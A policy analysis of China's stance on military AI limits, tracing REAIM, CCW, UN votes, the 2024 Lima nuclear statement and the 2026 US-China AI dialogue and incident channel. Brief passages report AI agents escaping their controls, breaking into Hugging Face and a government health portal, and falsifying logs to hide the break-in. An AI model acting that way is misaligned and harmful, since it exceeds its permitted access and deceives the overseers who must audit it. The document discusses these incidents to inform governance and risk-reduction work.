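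Six months later the defence minister, Dong Jun, urged other countries to hold "security dialogues" on AI, outer space and the deep sea. Speaking at the Xiangshan Forum, a yearly defence conference in Beijing, he also called for risk assessment and "the establishment of rules and governance", according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The report mentions no specific limit and no condition about the balance of power. The speech was still a change of tone from the years when the PLA twice kept AI off the agenda of its talks with the Pentagon. Washington sent only a mid-level Pentagon official, Cynthia Carras, but it usually sends a low-level delegation.

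### "Absolute military advantage"

These texts repeatedly ask countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made this request in the 2021 position paper, addressing it to "especially major countries". It repeated the request in a 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, adding that countries should not use AI to undermine "the legitimate security interests of others".

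China objects here to *absolute* advantage, which presumably means a lead so large that the other side could no longer defend itself or deter an attack. A country could be well ahead without having such a lead, as the United States is in nuclear warheads. A supporter of the parity claim could still read the phrase as a demand for equality, but the objection is much narrower than that. The phrase also doesn't ask the United States to let China catch up before talks begin.

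The phrase is better understood as a limit on whichever country is ahead. The white paper accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and the surrounding complaints about Asian alliances and missile deployments make clear that it means the United States. Two months earlier, Dong Jun had criticised an "obsession with absolute superiority" in military strength, in a speech that Laurie Chen of Reuters reported as containing several veiled criticisms of the United States. A rule against overwhelming superiority would not restrict China while it is behind, but it would if China ever took the lead.

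By March 2026 the wording had become sharper. In the English version of the defence ministry's bilingual transcript, Jiang Bin opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". The Chinese version uses a word that usually means hegemony, a term Chinese officials have long used to criticise American power. But the 2021 paper had already opposed using military AI to pursue hegemony, and using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.

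China's language against seeking an "absolute advantage" would be hard to turn into a treaty. China has never defined how large such an advantage is or how to measure it, and the texts don't tie it to any ceiling on computing power, weapons or models. This makes the language a poor tool for slowing the United States, whatever China intends. But it does conflict directly with some American goals. McGuire wants the United States to widen its lead in AI until China gives up trying to catch up, and Chinese officials could fairly describe that as seeking an absolute advantage.

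### What the strategists add

Officials must keep to agreed wording, while scholars and retired officers can explain more of the reasoning. The authority of these scholars and officers varies widely, and those who write in English are usually writing for foreigners.

McGuire's main evidence about Chinese military thinking is that PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle". The word sounds more combative in English than in the language of the Communist Party, which also speaks of a struggle against corruption, so it is weak evidence of whether these strategists would reject a particular agreement. A negotiator who sees talks as a contest can still sign a treaty that makes China safer. American officials also try to protect their advantages when they negotiate.

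The PLA's concept of legal warfare is better evidence for McGuire's suspicion. Kania explains that the PLA has traditionally tried to exploit international law more than to be bound by it, aiming to win the legal argument and use the law to restrict an opponent. She suggests that China's call for a ban might have been meant to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about such weapons. But she thinks the PLA is unlikely to send fully autonomous weapons into battle, because its command system is highly centralised and it hesitates to trust even junior officers with much freedom. If she is right, China's support for human control may be sincere, because the Party wants to control its own weapons.

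Zhou Bo comes closest to linking rules on AI with the balance of power. In 2020, when he was a senior colonel in the PLA, he wrote in *The New York Times* that as China "closes the gap with the United States", both sides would almost certainly need more rules in areas such as space, cyberspace and AI. The remark could mean that China will accept rules once it is stronger, or that two strong militaries will run into each other more often and need rules to avoid accidents. Zhou expected the need for rules to grow while the gap was closing, and he did not say China had to match the United States first. He was giving his own opinion, not PLA policy.

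Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister and was later vice chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Allen lists her among the Chinese officials who have published calls for talks with the United States on reducing the risks of AI. Her diplomatic career makes her a useful channel to Beijing, though she has never commanded troops.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University, describes a security dilemma that stands in the way of limits, in which China's and the United States' efforts to protect themselves make each other feel less safe. Xiao writes that China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain its AI development and preserve US hegemony. Xiao also cites the US government's AI Action Plan, which includes the phrase "winning the AI race".

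Xiao proposes rebuilding basic trust and does not mention parity. Each country would mark out sensitive areas where it refuses to cooperate and promise not to keep enlarging them, and the two would work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles. Xiao treats the 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons as a precedent showing that rivals can agree on matters of survival. Requiring trust could delay limits just as long as requiring parity, and trust is even harder to measure. But a trust requirement suggests a different American policy, because widening the US lead through tighter export controls would probably reduce trust further.

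The clearest statement of the fear McGuire describes came from the director of an institute on cyberspace governance at Fudan University. He warned in Global Times in October 2026 that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules". He was responding to Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, who had told a conference in Shanghai that China and the United States should learn from Cold War arms control. The director also wrote that China would not give up its right to develop advanced technologies.

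But he did not reject Rubin's idea. He thought Cold War arms control had depended on a shared interest in preventing human annihilation, and he did not list equal strength as a prerequisite. He suggested that China and the United States start with incident reporting, emergency channels, human control over critical systems, and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. As an example of the danger, he cited the OpenAI models that escaped their controls and broke into another company's systems in July 2026. None of his proposals would keep China from catching up, so they roughly fit the third explanation, in which China accepts only measures of that kind. But an opinion piece in a Party newspaper shows only that Beijing tolerates the argument.

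### Conditions and intentions

China ties nuclear limits to the balance of power. In the nuclear chapter of the white paper, it says that the countries with the largest arsenals must make drastic cuts first, and that the others should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The chapter on military AI has no such sequence. Beijing may have no parity condition for AI, or it may not have needed to state one yet. China often makes its statements about nuclear numbers in response to American requests for talks on capping its arsenal, and the United States has not proposed a comparable cap on military AI.

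The texts contain other demands that could matter as much. China wants the UN at the centre of any agreement and wants countries to remove "man-made barriers" to technology. If it insisted that Washington lift its chip controls before any limits took effect, it would in practice be asking for help in catching up first, which would come close to making parity a condition for limits. So far it has listed the removal of barriers alongside restraint on military AI, without making either a condition for the other.

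Public statements can be a poor guide to what China will do. Allen notes that China gained a good reputation from calling for dialogue on military AI while the PLA was refusing to take part in one. Refusing let the PLA avoid answering questions about its own systems. But in another case, China's public position did predict what it later agreed to. China called in 2021 for human control over weapons, and in 2024 Xi accepted that principle for decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement did not require him to reveal anything or give up a weapon.

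A statement would be more informative if the PLA had reason to oppose it. China could, for example, propose a ban on every lethal weapon that people cannot stop after launch, whether or not it learns or kills indiscriminately. China already expects acceptable weapons to be stoppable after launch. A binding ban would rule out drones that keep attacking after an enemy cuts their radio links, and the PLA might well want such drones in a war over Taiwan.

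## What has China accepted and refused in talks on military AI?

In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Six months earlier, Chinese officials had rejected an American proposal on the same subject. China was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons both times, so the gap cannot explain why its answer changed. At international meetings China has endorsed some non-binding texts on military AI and turned down others. Since 2025 the United States has voted against UN resolutions that China did not oppose.

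### The PLA declines to talk

China's earliest known refusals came when the PLA twice declined to discuss AI risk with the Pentagon, according to Allen. Allen, who was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center at the time of the refusals, wrote in his CSIS article that they were unclassified but the US government had never acknowledged them.

Allen illustrates the danger with a hypothetical Chinese early-warning system that relies on AI. If it wrongly reported an American attack, China might retaliate. A US commission on AI and national security had recommended in March 2021 that the Pentagon discuss such risks with the PLA. Both countries would suffer from such a mistake, so both had a reason to talk.

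The claim that China won't negotiate limits before it reaches parity does not explain why the PLA refused to talk, because talks alone would not have limited China's AI. The refusals also seem to count against the idea that China accepts whatever leaves it free to catch up. But by refusing, the PLA avoided questions about its own systems, and Allen writes that the United States knows very little about how the PLA tests its AI or prevents accidents. The Pentagon was already publishing its principles and procedures, so the PLA could learn about American practice without offering anything in return.

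Allen gives only the American side, and the PLA may have had reasons unrelated to AI. The PLA often treats contact with the Pentagon as a favour and withholds it when relations are bad. Later in 2022, for example, China cancelled several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

### The pledge that did not come in 2023

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to government talks on the risks of advanced AI and to reopen the military channels that China had closed. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones or out of the control of nuclear warheads, though the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported shortly before the meeting that they would. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, they also did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command, and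 left Sullivan to continue the discussion with Wang Yi.

In 2019 China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed on non-binding guidelines for autonomous weapons, under which humans remain responsible for their use and armies test them fully before deployment. In *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring*, Lau quotes the political scientist Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who doubted after the 2023 summit that China and the United States could go beyond what they had already agreed internationally.

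Lawfare's article suggests several reasons for China's caution in 2023, none of which depends on which country is stronger. China and the United States had hardly discussed military AI with each other. The United States had already promised on its own, in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, so it had nothing new to offer in exchange. People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, a bias called reactive devaluation.

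China's reluctance in November 2023 was not unusual, as other governments hesitated too. In February the United States had published a political declaration on military AI that asked countries to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but it dropped this clause from the November version to win more support. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the United Nations that the subject needed much more discussion and that the clause might have put countries off endorsing the declaration. She did not name the countries that objected.

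### A rejection in Geneva

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for AI talks that their presidents had agreed to hold. McGuire says the United States sent leading technical experts, who described the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats. He was well placed to know, but he cites the meeting to argue for tighter export controls.

The Chinese foreign ministry's summary partly supports him. The ministry said the Chinese side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, but it also called the discussion professional and constructive. "Diplomats" is a simplification, because the White House had announced that officials from China's economic planning agency would also attend. Neither government listed PLA officers among the participants.

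Later that year Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation, disclosed that China had rejected a proposal in Geneva to limit the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. *China won't rule out AI-controlled nuclear weapons*, an opinion piece by Gordon Chang in The Hill, quotes him as saying that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The US government has not published the wording of its proposal, so outsiders can't tell exactly what China rejected.

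Chang concludes that China intends to automate its launch decisions, but this looks less likely now that Xi has agreed to the principle. A government with no plans to do something may also refuse to rule it out, either because it wants a concession in return or because it fears that a promise will lead to questions about how its forces work.

The Chinese delegation may have lacked the authority to agree. Foreign ministry officials and economic planners could not accept a new rule for the country's nuclear forces without approval from China's top leaders, and refusing was safer for them than exceeding their instructions.

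### Why did Xi agree six months later?

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

The nuclear balance had hardly changed since May. Even if China had added 50 warheads in those six months, its stockpile would have grown from roughly 15 to 16 percent of the size of the American stockpile. That is too small a step towards parity to change China's policy.

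The statement required little of either side. The United States had already adopted the rule, and the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to want a machine making its most important decision. Neither president agreed to any means of verification, so neither had to fear inspections. But China could have agreed just as easily in May to keep a human in charge of a launch, so the ease of the commitment helps explain why an agreement was possible, but not why Xi accepted in November.

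A change in the wording could explain it. The 2022 American policy requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because leaders would rely on satellites, radar and analysts to know whether an attack was under way. Using software to do the analysis without human involvement could break the American rule even if a president made the final choice.

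The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could let an AI system monitor its satellites and warn of an attack, as long as a person decided whether to respond. The faulty early-warning system in Allen's example would not violate the statement. If the American proposal in Geneva resembled the 2022 policy, Xi accepted a much narrower commitment than the one his officials had rejected.

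A little more evidence for this explanation comes from September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting, when China declined to endorse an international document on military AI that contained the broader formula. But the document covered many other subjects, so China may have objected to something else.

The timing and setting had also changed. Xi had the authority to commit the armed forces, which his officials in Geneva lacked. He and Biden also needed something to announce, and Chinese officials may have saved the concession for Xi. Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier, which gave both presidents a reason to record an agreement before he took office.

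However, Xi had also met Biden in person in 2023 and made no such promise. One difference was the year of discussion in between, which included meetings between Sullivan and Wang in Bangkok in January 2024 and in Beijing that August. After the first summit, Lawfare's article had predicted that a shared position on AI in nuclear command would take much more talking. The most plausible explanation is that the two governments privately agreed on a narrower text, which the leaders then presented, though neither government has published a record of the negotiations that could confirm this.

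The reversal weakens the case for the strong version of the parity claim. If the rule in the Lima statement restricts China, Xi accepted a limit on military AI while China was still far behind. If it doesn't, China gave up nothing at Lima, but its earlier refusals weren't refusals of a real limit either, so they don't support the claim.

The weak version of the claim still holds, because the rule does not slow China's effort to catch up. McGuire says this is why the agreement is not a template for harder ones. The two presidents also left out drones and other conventional weapons, which the press had expected them to cover in 2023. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks in 2025.

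### The REAIM summits

China has become less supportive of the documents issued at the REAIM summits, the intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States were among about 60 countries that joined a "call to action" for responsible use of military AI, which created no obligations. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which contained the broader formula on nuclear decisions. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint.

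The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 85 countries took part and 35 signed the final declaration. Neither China nor the United States signed.

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. According to the department's summary, he repeated China's call for human control over weapons and promised that China would be open about its policy.

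Jin Liang, a reporter for the Party newspaper Beijing Daily, tried to explain why China had not signed. Jin called the principles vague and complained that they did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had started early. China was catching up quickly in military AI, Jin wrote, and needed to preserve room to develop and deploy it. This is close to the parity claim, because Jin attributes the refusal to China's wish to catch up. But Jin is a journalist, and Li may have had different reasons.

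Jin explains the American refusal in almost the same way, saying Washington feared that rules would slow its technology and reduce its lead. If the leading country and the trailing country both refuse limits to protect their position in a race, China would still have a motive to refuse after catching up, because it would still have a rival to stay level with or overtake.

The American refusal is also a reason not to read too much into the gap in AI capability. The United States endorsed the summit documents in 2023 and 2024 under Biden and declined in 2026 under Trump, although it led in AI throughout. China signed the first document, when it was further behind in frontier AI than it is now, but not the later ones. If it were waiting for parity, we would expect it to become more willing to sign as it caught up. However, the texts became more detailed after the first summit, so China may have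 objected to the added details rather than changed its mind about limits in general.

### Votes at the United Nations

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. China abstained the first time, while the United States voted in favour. By 2025 the United States was voting against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

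| First Committee vote | What the resolution called for | For | Against | Abstained | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on countries' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | In favour |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Did not vote against | Did not vote against |
| 2025 | Completion of a draft, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 | Did not vote against | Against |
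| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 | 5 | 9 | Did not vote against | Against |

The 2025 resolution treated negotiation as something for the future, as the wording quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025) shows. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations directly. Five countries opposed it (listed in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026), and nine abstained (The New Arab, *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*).

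The General Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI in December 2024, which asked for another report on countries' views. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. Resolutions like these are not binding, so a vote in favour would not have restricted China or the United States.

In October 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN that countries should negotiate a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025 it told the UN much the same, and again called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) the most appropriate forum for the subject.

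China uses the same phrase about nuclear negotiations, but for autonomous weapons it does not say what the conditions are. It may be waiting for an agreed definition or for the PLA to catch up. The phrase therefore supports the parity claim slightly more than the Chinese position papers do, since they mention no such conditions. But China could also use it as an excuse to delay for any other reason.

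### Three years of talks on autonomous weapons

China prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW, where the consensus rule gives it a veto. In November 2023 the members gave a group of government experts until 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain, but did not authorize it to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* describes a bitter meeting, which Russia held up for more than a day in a dispute over the rules of procedure.

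The expert group met for 30 days over the next three years to revise a draft by its Dutch chair. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. By September 2026, the group of supporters had grown to more than 70 countries, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

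The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither China nor the United States blocked it. A week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and on the need for enough human judgement and control to comply with the law of war. They had also agreed on measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible, but had left open whether any of this should become binding.

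The agreed text was weaker than many countries had wanted. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The delegate did not name those delegations. China may have been among them, or it may have let others remove the parts it disliked.

The countries disagreed about what to do next. Austria wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which could have meant either treaty negotiations or more discussion. Britain's position was almost as vague. The Chinese statement did not repeat the call for restraint in developing AI weapons that Ambassador Li Song had made at the previous review conference, as the South China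 Morning Post reported.

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted it to launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States instead proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that countries can update non-binding rules more quickly, and that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians if armies use it properly. *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Vesti, summarises the working paper based on a Newsweek report.

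The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years, not five, to develop an instrument. They will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States accepted a shorter deadline than it had proposed and the possibility of a treaty it opposed, and the countries that wanted a treaty did not get a commitment to negotiate one.

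Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that those two countries and Israel opposed binding rules. Neither article lists China among the opponents.

China's support in principle for binding rules on autonomous weapons is not strong evidence that it would accept a treaty, because it won't have to live under such rules as long as Washington and Moscow oppose them. If the United States dropped its opposition and pressed Russia to do the same, China would have to accept negotiations or block them in public. China doesn't face that choice under American policy, so the parity claim remains untested for binding limits.

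### The gap, the limit or the forum?

The record includes proposals at several levels of commitment, from conversations to a possible treaty.

| Proposal | Step of commitment | Chinese response | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guidelines on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Non-binding rules on use | Accepted | Accepted |
| Pentagon requests to discuss AI risk, by 2022 | Talks | Refused twice | Proposed them |
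| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Non-binding principles | Joined | Joined |
| Pledge on AI in nuclear command, November 2023 | Rule on use | Did not agree | Sought it |
| Intergovernmental talks on AI, 2023–24 | Talks | Accepted; attended one round | Accepted; attended one round |
| Limit on AI in nuclear launch, May 2024 | Rule on use | Rejected | Proposed it |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | Non-binding principles and rules on use | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
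| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Rule on use | Accepted | Accepted |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Non-binding principles | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| CCW experts' report, September 2026 | Draft elements, with no decision on whether they should bind | Accepted | Accepted |
| UN call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Talks on rules or limits on weapons | Did not vote against | Voted against |
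| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Rules on use or limits on weapons | Supports one "when conditions are ripe" | Opposed |
| Two more years of CCW work, November 2026 | Talks on a possible instrument | Accepted | Accepted after proposing five |

China's positions have not followed the military balance. On AI and nuclear weapons, China went from no agreement to rejection to acceptance within a year. The gap in frontier AI narrowed between the first and third REAIM summits, but China endorsed the first summit's outcome document and refused to endorse the third's. A government that was only waiting for parity would have refused the early proposals and become more willing as it grew stronger.

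China's answers depended more on what a proposal would have required it to reveal or change than on how demanding the proposal was. The PLA refused to talk about AI risk, although talks are the least demanding step, yet Xi later accepted a rule on how AI is used. Discussing early-warning systems could have exposed weaknesses in them, while the Lima statement required no disclosure.

China accepted only non-binding texts without inspection, as did the United States. No one in these talks offered China a cap on drones, chips or models, so we can't tell from the record whether it would refuse one. Even the proposals that China rejected would have done little to slow its efforts to catch up with the United States. All of this is consistent with the weak version of the parity claim, but doesn't seriously test it.

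The forum seems to make more difference. In the CCW, China accepted the guidelines, the experts' report and the new mandate. It endorsed only one of the three REAIM documents, and the PLA turned down the Pentagon. China appears most willing to agree when it has a veto over the text or when Xi can approve a short statement himself. It appears less willing when the United States or its allies ask it to endorse a text they largely wrote. Jin's complaint about Western-dominated rules fits this pattern, though China's support for the first REAIM document does not.

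The CCW's record may also make China look more cooperative than it is. The CCW adopts texts by consensus, so every adopted text is one China could tolerate. The same is true of the United States. Consensus also tends to produce weak texts, so it is hard to tell whether China accepts them because of the forum or because they demand little. The experts' work up to 2028 could help show which if it produces a draft treaty banning weapons that the PLA wants, because China would then have to decide whether to block a demanding limit in the forum it prefers.

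## Do the US-China AI talks of 2026 amount to negotiating limits?

The AI talks of 2026 produced a dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, neither of which would limit what the United States or China can build or use. The one possible limit is an understanding in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but only American officials have described it. As far as is known, neither government formally proposed a cap or a ban in these talks, so neither refused one.

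### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments planned a follow-up discussion of AI, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In late August, Bessent previewed an agenda that reportedly included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Around the same time, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as China's conditions. In it, the broadcaster asked that the talks separate real security threats from technological competition, and that Washington first prove that any rules would bind American companies too.

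Bessent met He Lifeng for the discussion in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, at the offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), but officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. The New York agenda also included tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

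Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the White House published the results late on 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the incident channel was not working yet. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*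 (2026) cites Reuters sources as saying the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate session. The Chinese readout, published in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cover only the presidents' conversation, which may have been the exchange. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times. None of these reports names a military official who took part in talks on AI.

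The two armed forces met separately, in a working group on crisis communication that held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November. In a statement carried by Xinhua, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said they had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, but he did not mention AI. There was no public sign that anyone was responsible for both these crisis talks and the AI talks between economic officials. It is not clear which group would handle an incident in which one country's military AI system malfunctioned near the other's forces.

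Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times says Beijing's main task before then is to stop further American export controls, and it mentions no AI agreement awaiting signature.

### Comparing the two accounts

The Chinese and American accounts of September nearly match on the dialogue and the channel, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows. They differ more on human control, and the November accounts differ on whether the presidents agreed to anything about military AI.

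| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | The same, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Misuse (September) | No matching line reported | The two countries can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI |
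| Human control (September) | No matching line reported | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Safety (November) | "Joint guardrails" and "reasonable regulations", in Trump's words | More communication and coordination to guard against safety risks |
| Military AI (November) | Humans always involved, and no autonomy in major military actions | No mention of military AI; AI should always remain under human control |

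In neither account did the governments promise to cap chips, models or weapons, or to let anyone inspect anything. They also left "incident" undefined.

Even the name of the technology is in dispute. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI", though according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), its account of Shenzhen used "super intelligence" when describing Trump's remarks. The name itself matters little, but American officials had already announced one agreement that Chinese texts did not reflect.

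There is reason for caution about the Shenzhen understanding on military AI because, as VOA points out, it appears in no written statement released after the talks. The evidence for it is mainly a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November. Xi's line about human control does not confirm it, because he used nearly the same words about AI in general when he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July.

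Bessent also described the understanding in three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

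A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision would be very different from a rule that a human must be involved only in launching a major operation. Suppose a commander orders 500 drones to attack an enemy port, and the drones then choose their own targets. The attack would break the first rule each time a drone picked a target, but it would comply with the second because the commander gave the order. A single drone attacking a patrol boat on its own might not count as a major operation, in which case the second rule wouldn't apply.

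Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. An officer who approved each recommendation after two seconds would be "involved" but would have little control over the decisions.

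The Pentagon is acting as though the understanding permits autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the Pentagon's use of AI and drones. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

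### Confidence-building or arms control?

The 2026 talks did not produce a limit on weapons or on frontier AI. On the five-step scale of commitment, the dialogue and any exchange of testing methods count as talks, and the incident channel is a confidence-building measure. The Shenzhen understanding would be a rule on use if China confirmed it and the two governments agreed on what it forbids.

Lonergan judged the dialogue and the channel similarly on 6 November, before the Shenzhen meeting. She argues that both governments face a trade-off between the military advantages of AI and the danger of bringing it into the decisions of two nuclear powers.

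Confidence-building measures suit this situation because they let the competition continue. In Lonergan's view, the channel would succeed if it reduced the risk of accidental escalation, even if it restrained neither side. She thinks Cold War experience with such measures can help, but that today's politics and the nature of AI create new difficulties.

McGuire told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Lonergan views the results similarly, but McGuire explains them by the balance of power, while she puts more weight on the measures' purpose.

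Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, The Straits Times reports. If Chan is right, parity could make agreement harder, because an American president might feel less free to negotiate once China had caught up. The claim that China will negotiate only after reaching parity doesn't account for this possible change in American willingness.

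### What the incident channel would need

The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July show why the two governments might want a channel of communication. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

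Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before either government could warn the other, each would first need a domestic system that required its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

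A low threshold could send so many warnings through the channel that officials stopped treating them as urgent, and companies would have to reveal more about their unreleased models. If the threshold were high, the other government might find the intruder before the warning came.

A warning would also have to be believable, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the same channel to call it an accident. To convince the other side, the sender might have to share the agent's logs or explain how the model escaped, which could expose secrets about its defences. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

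China's agreement to the channel is therefore only modest evidence of restraint. The best-known accidents of 2026 involved American models, so at first most of the warnings might go from Washington to Beijing. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders' greatest fear is an American company rushing out a model it cannot control. In that case, the channel would mainly give China information it wants. We would learn more about China's intentions if a Chinese company's agent caused an accident and Beijing reported it.

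China's acceptance is still somewhat surprising, given its long reluctance to adopt nuclear risk-reduction measures. It agreed to the principle of an AI warning channel while it was behind in both nuclear weapons and AI, so weakness alone does not explain that reluctance. But China's willingness will be tested when officials have to settle what they must disclose.

### Calls to slow down

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Neither the White House nor the Chinese foreign ministry took up the idea, though their responses differed.

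On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He did not cite a Chinese refusal, and according to *The Economist*, Chinese diplomats had suggested a pause. The Center for American Progress notes that his remark leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change the American position. His argument depends on a prediction that Washington could test by asking China.

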